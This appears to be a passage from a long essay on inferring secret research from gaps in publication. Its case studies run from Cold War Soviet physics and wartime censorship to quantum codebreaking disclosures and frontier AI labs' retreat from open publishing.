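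### Reading Soviet journals in bulk

In August 1947, two months after the new secrecy rules, the CIA began abstracting every Soviet scientific article it could get. Bagnall's *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes* described the work for other intelligence officers in 1958. At first there were few journals, and Soviet censorship made the supply erratic. The CIA still learned a surprising amount about research in progress, but almost nothing about its practical application.

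American agencies could get 87 Soviet scientific journals in 1952, 165 in 1954 and 328 by April 1956. By 1958 they were also getting about 3,000 books a year. Translating everything would have meant about 1.5 million pages a year at a cost of more than six million dollars, and would have required more linguists than were available.

The agencies therefore divided the work. The Library of Congress published an index of the titles of every article and book it received. The CIA screened all the journals and issued a twice-monthly digest covering atomic energy, guided missiles, electronics and other priorities, along with news about Soviet scientists and their organizations. It also kept a card index of Soviet scientific institutions. The Air Force wanted fuller coverage and abstracted 137 journals from cover to cover. According to the CIA's *Dust That Isnt There*, in February 1958 the Air Force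 could have some 94 journals abstracted overseas, while one of its own units handled another 42 and every available Soviet book, at 100 to 150 books a month.

Bagnall describes no procedure for noticing when papers stopped appearing. He comes closest when he says that an interdepartmental committee would monitor and try to anticipate changes in what the Soviet Union released, so that the agencies could adjust how they processed the material. His system was designed to find valuable papers. A digest is useful for that but poor for finding gaps, because a scientist who stops writing drops out of it. To find gaps, an analyst would have needed the complete index, the card file on institutions, and a reason to check a particular group.

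The growing supply of journals also made the baseline unreliable. Between 1952 and 1956 the number of available journals nearly quadrupled, so an analyst counting papers could have seen growth in a subject that Soviet scientists were abandoning. If a journal failed to arrive, every subject it covered would have seemed to go quiet. Soviet publishers were slow, mainly because they lacked capacity, and the delays made gaps harder to date. An analyst could avoid some of these mistakes by following the same journals over time and measuring each subject as a share of everything those journals printed.

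The CIA compiled a separate digest of Soviet items on the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide program of earth science in 1957 and 1958. It issued the digest under the cover of the Commerce Department because intelligence interest in the subject was sensitive. If Soviet officials had known which subjects interested the CIA, they could have withheld papers on them or published misleading ones.

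Simon Kassel, who studied Soviet science at RAND, a research organization that worked for the US military, saw no need for secret Soviet military laboratories to duplicate the country's open research, as some Western analysts believed they did. *The Relationship Between Science and the Military in the Soviet Union* (Kassel, 1974) analysed ten examples of open Soviet research. Many projects at the Soviet Academy of Sciences had exact American equivalents that Defense Department agencies carried out or funded. If Kassel was right, the Soviet military could use openly published work, and continued publication was poor evidence that it had no interest in a subject. The fission example in the previous section assumed instead that a weapons program would almost certainly stop publication. That assumption is reasonable for a wartime bomb project but not for basic research years away from a weapon.

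### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

In May 1977 *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon to destroy incoming missiles with a beam of charged particles. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977) drew on evidence assembled under Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of Air Force intelligence. Most of the controversy concerned a large, unexplained facility near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

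Keegan's team used satellite observations, conversations between Soviet and Western physicists, and the contents of published Soviet papers on high-energy physics. A panel of Air Force advisers had argued that nobody could control or stabilize such a beam. Keegan's physicists then searched for Soviet work on each of the panel's objections and concluded that Soviet scientists had already overcome them all. But a country can publish research on every component of a weapon without planning to put them together.

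In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov toured American fusion laboratories and openly described how to use electron beams to compress fusion fuel. American officials then classified much of what he had told them as top secret and withheld it for a time. A reader who saw only American publications could have mistaken this silence for a sign of an American discovery.

The CIA's Nuclear Intelligence Board rejected Keegan's conclusion. Robinson quoted an official who said the board at first found it hard to imagine that the Soviet Union could have perfected about seven critical technologies there without the United States detecting them. Like Flerov, the board argued from silence, but it took silence as evidence against a secret program. Its argument depended on how likely the United States was to detect such work, which Soviet secrecy was meant to make less likely.

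The board was right about the weapon. Pike explains in *The Death-Beam Gap* (1992) that the facility tested reactors for nuclear rockets, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it to produce thrust. A visit by foreign specialists in September 1992 confirmed this. The table compares Keegan's interpretation of each piece of evidence with Pike's explanation.

| Evidence | Interpretation as a beam weapon | Actual purpose |
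|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long | Housing for an accelerator and its power supply | Servicing three test reactors |
| Huge steel segments for underground spheres | Storing energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Cryogenic pumping of the beam tubes | Supplying the underground tanks |
| Rings of precisely placed sensors | Tracking the beam or measuring its impact | Monitoring radiation from open-air tests |
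| Large hydrogen flames | Beam tests | Hydrogen expelled by the rocket reactors |

Soviet silence made this false positive easier to make, although missing papers did not cause it. The Soviet Union had not announced a nuclear rocket program, and it began its tests after the United States had ended its own. American physicists and the CIA considered about 20 explanations for the site, including a commercial reactor project and a supersonic ramjet, an engine that compresses air by its own forward speed. Pike finds no indication that anyone suggested a nuclear rocket. Semipalatinsk did have a secret program, so evidence of secrecy did not count against Keegan. He needed evidence that fitted a beam weapon better than any other secret project, including projects nobody had thought of.

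President Carter and his defense secretary, Harold Brown, publicly rejected the claim of a breakthrough, but Pike credits the furor with giving political impetus to a significant expansion of American research on directed-energy weapons. Work began on a chemical laser in 1978, and contracts for a targeting system followed in 1979. These projects later formed the basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program of the 1980s. The Western reports also reached young Russian scientists, some of whom were reportedly thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk, where they expected to work on "Keegan's beam".

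Keegan's idea had some basis, because Soviet scientists had also used a reactor at Semipalatinsk to test ideas for lasers powered by nuclear reactions. Pike nonetheless ranks the misidentification among the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. He attributes it mainly to a habit of assuming the worst, supported by people whose programs stood to gain money and influence.

### Five teams that stopped publishing

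During the dispute over Semipalatinsk, RAND searched Soviet journals for evidence of a beam weapon. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, lists two notes from a series on whether a Soviet program existed and what its history might have been. One, from August 1981, is about switches for very short, powerful electrical pulses.

The missing researchers appear in a later RAND report, *Soviet Research on the Transport of Intense Relativistic Electron Beams* (Wells, 1987). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, paid for the study. Wells examined 15 years of Soviet papers on sending beams of very fast electrons through air. Such a beam turns the air along its path into plasma, an electrically conducting gas, which can help hold the beam together. But the beam may become unstable and swing from side to side, an effect physicists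 call the hose instability. A beam weapon in the atmosphere would need to overcome this problem over long distances.

Wells listed the members of each team and found that five important experimental teams had disappeared from the journals around 1980. Two were in Kharkov, and there was one each in Tomsk, Leningrad and Moscow. Their disappearance was not visible in the total numbers of papers and active authors, which made the field look as if it were flourishing in the open. The number of papers rose unevenly, and more than tripled between 1983 and 1984, while the number of authors climbed steeply from 1980.

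Other teams were publishing on much the same problems, so the Soviet Union had not lost interest in the subject. Wells considered two explanations:

1. The authorities had transferred the whole program to new teams and disbanded the old ones.
2. The new teams had taken over the part that was suitable for publication, while the old ones had moved to a more advanced, classified phase.

He preferred the second because, he reported, the scientists had stopped publishing "in any area of science". If their team had merely lost its funding and disbanded, some of them would probably have published work on other subjects from elsewhere.

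Wells's reference list allows a rough test of whether the gaps could have been luck. Each team's publication rate is the number of its papers he cites divided by the number of calendar years from the first to the last. The table shows the chance, using the formula from the previous section, that a team continuing at that rate would have published nothing from the year after its last cited paper to the end of 1984.

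| Team | Papers cited | Years without a paper, to 1984 | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk, led by Usov | 6, from 1976 to 1978 | 6 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| Kharkov, Berezin's team | 9, from 1971 to 1979 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Leningrad | 4, from 1973 to 1978 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Moscow | 2, from 1977 to 1981 | 3 | 30% |
| Kharkov, Tkach's team | 3, from 1974 to 1982 | 2 | 51% |

These figures are crude, because Wells may not have cited every paper, and two or three papers are too few to establish a rate. They do suggest that some of the five gaps were more informative than others. The Tomsk team had published two papers a year and then nothing, so something had clearly changed. Tkach's team in Kharkov had never published often on this subject, so a two-year gap would occur about half the time even if nothing had changed. All five cases would be stronger if the scientists had stopped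 publishing in every field, as Wells claimed, but confirming that would require their complete publication records.

Wells also overstated the claim. He wrote of the "total absence of the previous authors in the literature of the 1980s", yet his own reference list includes papers by members of these teams from 1980, 1981 and 1982. He may have meant the years after their last papers. He called the disappearance of the five teams coincident, but the last papers he cites from them are spread over about four years. If one order had classified all the work, the teams would probably have stopped publishing closer together, even allowing for printing delays. The spread fits separate decisions better, some of which could have been to classify a project and others to end one.

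Wells listed two explanations, disbanded teams and a secret beam program, but the old teams might instead have moved to a different kind of secret work. Scientists who could build powerful electron accelerators would have been useful to other military projects, and they could not have published from those either. Keegan's critics similarly left out the nuclear rocket.

A more serious problem is that Wells treated both publication and silence as signs of growth. He cited the rise in papers and authors as evidence that Soviet research had greatly increased, then cited the disappearance of the five teams as further evidence. Both inferences could be correct, since the papers came from different groups. But an analyst who takes more papers to mean more work, and fewer papers to mean more secret work, will find growth whatever the journals contain. To avoid this, the analyst would have to decide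 beforehand what pattern would suggest a shrinking program.

Wells suggested a more modest explanation for the surge of 1984. The Soviet authorities might have declassified earlier research and let researchers publish it all at once. If so, many of the papers described old work, and the field may not have grown much. His way of counting authors made the problem worse because he treated each author as active from a year before their first paper until a year after their last. A group of new authors who first published in 1984 would also have raised the count for 1983.

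The published experiments gave only weak support to the idea of a weapon. Electron beams that can travel through gas are also useful for nuclear fusion, where they can deliver energy to a fuel pellet. But beams travel much less efficiently through air than through other gases, especially helium, which fusion researchers usually prefer. The Soviet interest in air was therefore a clue that the work might be for a weapon. Most of the papers did not mention an application, although a few referred to welding, cutting and boring holes.

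The beams in most of these experiments had energies of 1.5 million electron volts or less and travelled at most three metres. Robinson had estimated that a weapon would need between one billion and 100 billion electron volts per particle, at least hundreds of times as much. Wells therefore wrote that the published data could not establish that a weapons program existed, and called the missing teams only an "indirect hint" of military involvement.

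Wells also identified a missing topic. In 1974 Gurgen Askaryan, at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow, reported using a laser to create a channel of thin air and sending a pulse of electrons through it. For several hundred microseconds, the air inside was 10 to 20 times less dense than the air around it. Such a channel was an obvious way to guide a beam over a longer distance. Wells found other statements on the subject by Askaryan's group but no recent publications, and believed that the authorities were censoring it. As with element 93, it was reasonable to notice that nothing had been published to follow up a successful first experiment. But this was a preliminary test by one group, and physicists abandon many such tests, even promising ones, when the next step proves too difficult or expensive.

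Two years before Wells's report, RAND's *Soviet Free-Electron Laser Research* (Kassel, 1985) described a similar gap between theory and experiment. It compared Soviet and American work on a laser that produces light from a beam of fast electrons. Soviet theoretical work was vigorous and involved many outstanding scientists, but the published experimental work was not as strong. One possible reason was that experiments had been done but kept secret.

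A shortage of suitable machines would have produced the same pattern. Wells found that the high-current experiments in Soviet journals used weaker and poorer-quality beams than American experiments, one of which used an accelerator of 50 million electron volts. He called the absence of high-energy, high-current work in the Soviet Union "striking". If Soviet laboratories could not build such machines, their physicists would have had good reason to concentrate on theory. An analyst could try to distinguish the two explanations by looking for purchases of specialized equipment, or for new buildings with an unusually large supply of electricity. Analysts can misread even these signs, as they did at Semipalatinsk, so they would also have to consider other uses for the equipment and buildings.

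The most practical result of Wells's work was a list of institutes for an intelligence service to watch and physicists to ask about at conferences. This was much more useful than a general suspicion that the Soviet Union was hiding something. Wells could compile the list because Soviet physicists had published enough under their own names in the 1970s for their later absence to be noticeable. Nobody could have done the same in 1950, when few Soviet journals reached the West and their supply was unreliable.

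### Searching for nuclear programs by computer

With computers, analysts can now follow far more scientists than Bagnall's abstractors could. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) applied bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations, to about two decades of open research in nuclear physics and engineering. It mapped the networks connecting researchers and how they changed over time, and used a text-mining program to classify each publication by the weapons-related capability it suggested. It then combined these classifications to assess authors, organizations, cities and whole countries.

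Kas and colleagues report that their method can identify popular topics in research related to nuclear weapons, assess each country's level of expertise, and distinguish established countries from emerging ones. This helps describe who knows what, but detecting a secret program is a different task because a country's expertise often doesn't match its intentions. Japan and Canada have many nuclear experts but no nuclear weapons. A government with a secret program may also withhold its best work and appear less capable than it is.

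Ranking countries by their fission papers in 1943 would have put Germany far ahead of the United States, which was building the bomb. Avoiding this mistake would have required comparing each country's papers with what its physicists had published a few years earlier.

More recently, *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) tries to predict how expertise will develop, using dynamic graph transformers, which are neural networks that learn from the changing connections in a research community. For nuclear research, it starts with a sample of 531,000 papers published between 2015 and 2021 from the Web of Science, a large index of journals. It selects those with at least one of about 50 keywords in the title or abstract, then adds 105,000 papers from another index, Scopus.

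A forecast of this kind could be adapted to look for gaps. If the model predicted that a specialist in uranium metallurgy would publish three papers next year and none appeared, the shortfall would measure the silence. Each person would have their own baseline, which is better than assuming that everyone publishes at a steady rate. The model could also allow for a general decline in the subject. It would still have to be trained on what usually happens when people retire, change jobs or have children, because otherwise it would flag many of these ordinary absences as suspicious.

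The choice of papers would matter as much as the model. The keywords include "plutonium", "centrifuge" and "enriched uranium", but also "civil engineer", "hydrodynamic" and "international community". A search this broad is sensible for studying expertise across a whole field, but it could make the papers relevant to a gap hard to find among many others. The Web of Science sample averages about 76,000 papers a year before the keywords narrow it. If 12 specialists who each wrote two papers a year stopped publishing, the total would fall by 24, or about 0.03 per cent. No one would notice this in the overall count, so the search would have to follow individual authors.

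Tracking individual authors creates another problem, because many stop publishing for ordinary reasons. If a computer tracks 100,000 authors and five per cent stop this way each year, it will report 5,000 disappearances a year, with the 12 specialists somewhere among them. An analyst can narrow the search to people who worked on the same specialized subject, stopped publishing within a year or two of each other and did not reappear in any other field. Wells used a manual version of this test. The test would remove most retirements and career changes, but it would still pick up a closed laboratory or a team that a company had hired.

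High accuracy would not be enough to show that such a system worked. If ten of 10,000 research groups are working on secret weapons, a system that clears all 10,000 is right 99.9 per cent of the time but finds none of the ten. An analyst would need to know how many real programs the system had detected and how many innocent groups it had wrongly flagged. It can be tested on only a few confirmed secret nuclear programs. Researchers who know when those programs began may also adjust the search until it finds them, and it may then do much worse on the next program.

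Scientists can also keep publishing while their country develops a capability that worries others. Iranian nuclear specialists have remained active in the open literature, sometimes writing with chemists and materials scientists. In such cases, an analyst may learn more from new combinations of subjects and co-authors than from waiting for a silence. A search for people who stopped publishing would also miss a program that recruited students before their first paper or, as in some secret cryptography, used staff who had never published on the subject.

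## Can secret work leave no gap?

Public-key cryptography began as secret work that no reader of journals could have noticed. In ordinary encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. With public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret another that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others could overhear.

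Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a factoring method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997 that its own staff had been first. Hardly anyone outside government had published on cryptography in the early 1970s, so there was no baseline, and silence had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Following individual authors would not have helped either, because Cocks had joined GCHQ at 22, after studying number theory, and had no earlier cryptography publications that could have stopped.

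IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In this technique, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference carries through the cipher. Some differences come out more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, apparently knew the technique already. IBM strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about it.

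Outsiders did not know the attack existed, so they could not notice that papers on it were missing. They did notice that IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the substitution tables in DES, and some critics suspected a back door. IBM and the NSA were in fact hiding their knowledge of the attack. Biham and Shamir, who rediscovered it, found that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. The cipher's design was therefore evidence that its designers knew of the attack, but only someone who had rediscovered the attack could recognise that evidence.

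### The censor's dilemma

Fission was harder to hide, because journalists had been writing about atomic power since 1939. *Secrets of Victory*, Sweeney's history of American wartime censorship, describes how officials tried to stop them without revealing why. By March 1943 local newspapers were reporting on the construction of huge factories near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Pasco, Washington. The army asked the Office of Censorship for a complete blackout. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the office's press division, replied that this was impossible because the papers had taken much of their information from public records and the sites employed thousands of workers. He also feared that compulsory censorship would make journalists curious.

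Howard suggested a confidential note to editors in the two states, reminding them of the existing rule on secret weapons. But editors near the factories would have guessed what the note was about. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought even the draft revealed "entirely too much". In the end the office wrote to every newspaper and radio station in the country. George Strong, the head of army intelligence, whistled through his teeth when Howard told him how many people would see the message.

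The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *media censorship* dates the note to 28 June 1943. The note asked editors to print nothing about war experiments involving atomic energy or fission, heavy water, cyclotrons, or any of nine elements. Strong had suggested hiding uranium among elements that did not matter. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces a passage, apparently from Groves's memoirs, in which the writer recalls the same use of decoy words and a rule against publishing anything that might attract attention to the project. The decoys were a poor disguise, because a physicist who saw uranium, heavy water and atomic fission on one list would have known which elements to ignore.

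Most editors did not understand the note, but they obeyed it. A trade magazine reported in 1945 that science writers had been discussing uranium and cyclotrons, and that the discussion "stopped immediately". The note created a second publication gap, in the popular press, three years after American physicists began withholding papers from the journals. When the Associated Press asked what the note was meant to hide, a censor admitted, after some prodding, that it covered things the War and Navy Departments were working on.

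The new gap was far from complete. Groves's staff later counted 77 published references to the project and related subjects since the note. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, judges the worst to be an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944. John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, named Los Alamos, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and repeated local talk of tremendous explosions and a rumour that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop aircraft engines. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein finds no sign that the Axis powers made much use of the article. A spy would have learned far more from it than from counting missing stories, because it named the site and the man in charge.

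Radar shows the dilemma more plainly. In February 1943 the Joint Chiefs of Staff banned all publicity about it. According to Sweeney, reporters concluded that anything worth such an extraordinary effort to keep secret must be newsworthy. Byron Price, the director of censorship, thought the ban was pointless because people had written a good deal about radar before the war and the enemy had it too. That spring the government released a statement on radar's history, its basic principles and its use in finding ships and planes. This gave journalists something to print and let the censors refuse everything else. Leaks continued, but the statement was a sensible compromise because it revealed what the enemy already knew and made the remaining silence look more like ordinary wartime caution.

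### Did a magazine editor talk the army out of it?

The best-known version of the dilemma comes from science fiction. In March 1944 *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent of the "Seilla" who must destroy an atomic bomb built by the "Sixa". The plot is thin, and much of the story is technical explanation, including the separation of uranium-235 and the design of a fuse. *Flying Cars and Food Pills* describes how Arthur Riley, of the army's Counter-Intelligence Corps, arrived unannounced at the office of the editor, John W. Campbell, on 8 March. Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008) reports that investigators were also alarmed that Cartmill lived in a town called Manhattan Beach.

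There was no leak. The historian Albert Berger later reconstructed the inquiry. According to Lynceans, a website that quotes Berger's article, Cartmill told the investigators that most of the technical material came from Campbell's letters and the rest from his own general knowledge. The article also lists stories from 1934 onward that had mentioned atomic weapons.

Campbell is supposed to have told the army that if such stories vanished from his magazine, the enemy would guess why. The claim was in print by April 1946, when *Scientifictionist* (1946), a fan magazine, wrote that he had convinced the army that suppression would be "a deadly tip-off to the enemy". But that was after Hiroshima, when the anecdote made Campbell look clever, and he was probably its source. According to some later accounts, the authorities asked him to print no more stories on the subject during the war. Campbell's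 magazine did publish "The Piper's Son", set after an atomic war, in 1945. He may have won the argument, or the army may not have cared about a story with no physics in it.

The inquiry is well documented, but Campbell's influence on its outcome is not. If he did use the argument, he probably overstated it. If *Astounding* printed four atomic stories a year, their absence would have looked unusual only after nine months, by the test used earlier, and even then a reader could have attributed it to fashion. Howard and Price had better grounds for the same worry, because they were dealing with thousands of journalists who would notice an order at once.

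### Withholding quietly

A research group can avoid a conspicuous stop by reducing its output slowly. Suppose it normally publishes 12 papers a year and cuts this to 9, then 6, then 3, then none. If output varied only by chance around an average of 12, the group would publish 9 or fewer papers in 24 per cent of years. Taking each previous year's count as the new average, the chance of a fall from 9 to 6 or fewer is 21 per cent, from 6 to 3 or fewer about 15 per cent, and from 3 to none 5 per cent. A reader who compares each year only with the last will therefore see little to worry about until the fourth year, while one who keeps the original baseline of 12 will become suspicious in the second, because chance alone would produce six or fewer papers less than 5 per cent of the time.

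While tapering its output, the group must still publish 18 papers, some of which may help a rival. Deliberate tapering is hard to document because a successful taper looks like a field losing interest. The slow decline of fission papers in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and 1941 had a similar effect, but nobody seems to have planned it that way.

The group can instead publish harmless work by the same authors. Breit's committee allowed something like this when it passed innocuous fission papers, and the method would have defeated Wells's search for missing Soviet beam physicists. But it takes time from people the secret project needs, and a specialist can still notice that an expected follow-up paper is missing. A seemingly harmless paper may also contain a useful part of the secret, as Google discovered in 2026.

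Delaying publication is easier, since scientists are often slow to write up their results. Computer security researchers commonly warn the maker of a faulty product and wait before publishing. Aaronson writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that the wait is often 90 days. An outsider would have trouble telling a delay of that length from an ordinary one. But a delay keeps the work secret only temporarily, and someone else may publish in the meantime.

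Researchers can protect their claim to a secret discovery by leaving a dated record. Robert Hooke published his law of springs in 1676 as an anagram and explained it two years later. Joliot's team left a sealed note on uranium chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences in October 1939, where it stayed sealed until after the war. Breit's promise to print withheld papers with their original dates served the same purpose. A private deposit reveals nothing, but the author gets no credit until someone opens it.

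Today an author can post a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can calculate the text from the hash, but anyone who has the text can recalculate the hash and confirm the match. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who had heard about an unreleased Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono recovered the title within hours or days by having two AI models guess every plausible wording. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. Posting even a secure hash reveals that a secret exists, while keeping a sealed envelope in a drawer does not.

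### A silence announced in advance

Outside AI, the closest present-day parallel to fission is quantum codebreaking. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects web traffic and Bitcoin. No such machine exists yet. Researchers publish estimates of how many qubits and operations an attack would need so that people know how quickly they must replace these systems.

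Schrottenloher (2026) notes in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a standard RSA key fell from 20 million in 2021 to one million in a more recent paper. Early in 2026, a group in Sydney lowered the estimate to below 100,000 by using a type of error correction that is harder to build.

Late in 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he expected people who make detailed estimates for quantum codebreaking to stop publishing them eventually, and warned that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he compared this to the history of fission research. Frisch had helped to explain fission in *Nature* in 1939, but a year later he and Peierls sent their estimate for a uranium bomb only through military channels.

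Aaronson's suspicion was partly right. Around the middle of that year, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, had found a way to attack elliptic curves with far fewer computing resources, and he had not published it. Aaronson may have had more than a feeling to go on, since he wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that an early heads-up about Google's results had made him think of Frisch and Peierls. He didn't say when he got the heads-up. Nobody could have detected Gidney's silence from the literature. Gidney says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he often takes months to write up a result, so a gap of about ten months was not unusual.

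Cryptographers disagreed with the comparison to fission. Nadia Heninger told Aaronson that her field had debated this for decades and firmly favored publication, after a waiting period where necessary. One difference is that a codebreaking estimate helps people defend themselves, because a company that learns its encryption is weaker than it thought can replace it. Publishing the critical mass of uranium in 1940 would have given nobody a way to stop a bomb.

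Censors had faced this problem before. In May 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb killed a pregnant woman and five children on a church outing in Oregon, at a time when the press was not reporting on the balloons at the U.S. government's request. The silence kept news of where the balloons landed from reaching Japan, but it also left people in those areas unaware that they were dangerous to touch.

### Proving a result without showing it

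Google tried to warn cryptocurrency's defenders without helping attackers. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the elliptic curve cryptography used by Bitcoin in about nine minutes, given some preparation. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times higher. The team had always published its circuits, the exact sequences of operations an attack would use. This time it kept them secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. Google had also consulted the US government, according to the company's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

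A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he knows the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red.

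Google had to prove something more complicated: that it had a circuit of a stated size that could add two points on the Bitcoin curve, the most expensive step in Shor's algorithm. It worked like this:

1. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input, and published a hash of the circuit so that it could not switch to another one later.
2. The program uses the circuit itself to generate about 9,000 random test questions. This replaces the friend's random swaps, because Google cannot choose easy questions.
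3. The program runs the circuit on every question, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
4. Other software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and accepted the circuit. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The tests do not show that the circuit always works. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass every test about once in 8,000 attempts, so someone determined to cheat could keep making small changes to a faulty circuit until it passed. This hardly matters here, because Shor's algorithm only needs point addition to work on most inputs.

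The checking program was a more serious weak point. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found flaws in Google's code in April and used them to produce a false proof that beat Google's on every measure. Google fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific claims. But anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the checking software as well as the mathematics.

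Such a proof is an extreme form of result disclosure, which AI companies also practise. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their proof revealed two facts about the method, both of which specialists would have expected. Rivals also learned from it that a better circuit existed, roughly how big it was and who had it. The physicists of 1940 had tried to hide all the equivalent facts about their own work.

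### How long the secret lasted

André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched Google's circuits in about two months and published his own in full. His versions need about 1.5 per cent more qubits and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Four months before the proof, the team had explained a more compact way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer, in a paper on a different algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve, so Google would have had to withhold that paper as well to keep the circuit secret.

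Gidney had not expected the secret to survive the year, and he gives more general reasons why proofs like this will fail. Announcing a solution without sharing it attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists spares them the worry that they are wasting their time. If quantum computers were already in use, criminals or governments could also learn from the proof whom to threaten. He concludes that researchers should simply publish.

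The attention he predicted soon arrived. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to improve the same kind of circuit. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of demanding operations. By 26 July the best score was more than 50 per cent below Google's. The contest set a slightly easier task, so the organisers also built a version closer to Google's, which used 1,162 qubits against Google's 1,175 and still needed fewer operations. In the same month a group with Chinese state funding published *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026). New estimates for RSA were still appearing in November, as *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reported.

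Gidney's ordinary slowness had concealed the discovery for about ten months, while the proof protected the method for only two. The comparison is not entirely fair, since more people were working on the problem by 2026, but it suggests that someone who only wants to keep a method secret should say nothing. Google also wanted to warn the public, so it had to accept the attention a warning would draw.

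By the end of 2026 the warnings were coming from AI labs. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards intended to replace the vulnerable systems. Aaronson explains that the attack would be impractical even on a large quantum computer. Anthropic released that work, but *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that other findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, still unpublished, had prompted the NSA to tell everyone to upgrade.

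Rumours of hidden discoveries had circulated beforehand, and Mowshowitz traces much of the early speculation to a misreading of Aaronson, who had said that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". As with Google's circuit, people learned from hints and official warnings, not from a gap in the journals, that something was being withheld.

In December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their research on breaking encryption at the Trump administration's request, according to press reports that Mowshowitz relays in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. If these labs publish nothing on codebreaking in 2027, outsiders will already know of a request that could explain the silence. But they won't be able to tell from the silence whether the labs really stopped or what they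 had found before the pause.

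## How far have frontier AI labs withdrawn from open publication?

The companies that held back cryptography results in 2026 had already stopped explaining how they build their models, though ten years earlier they had explained a great deal. Technology companies were then luring academics from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*). In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. AI was an exception in an industry that usually keeps its work secret, so the baseline for judging today's labs is an unusually open period.

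### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told his co-founder Elon Musk in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI made the email public in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

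In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It did not give commercial competition as a reason.

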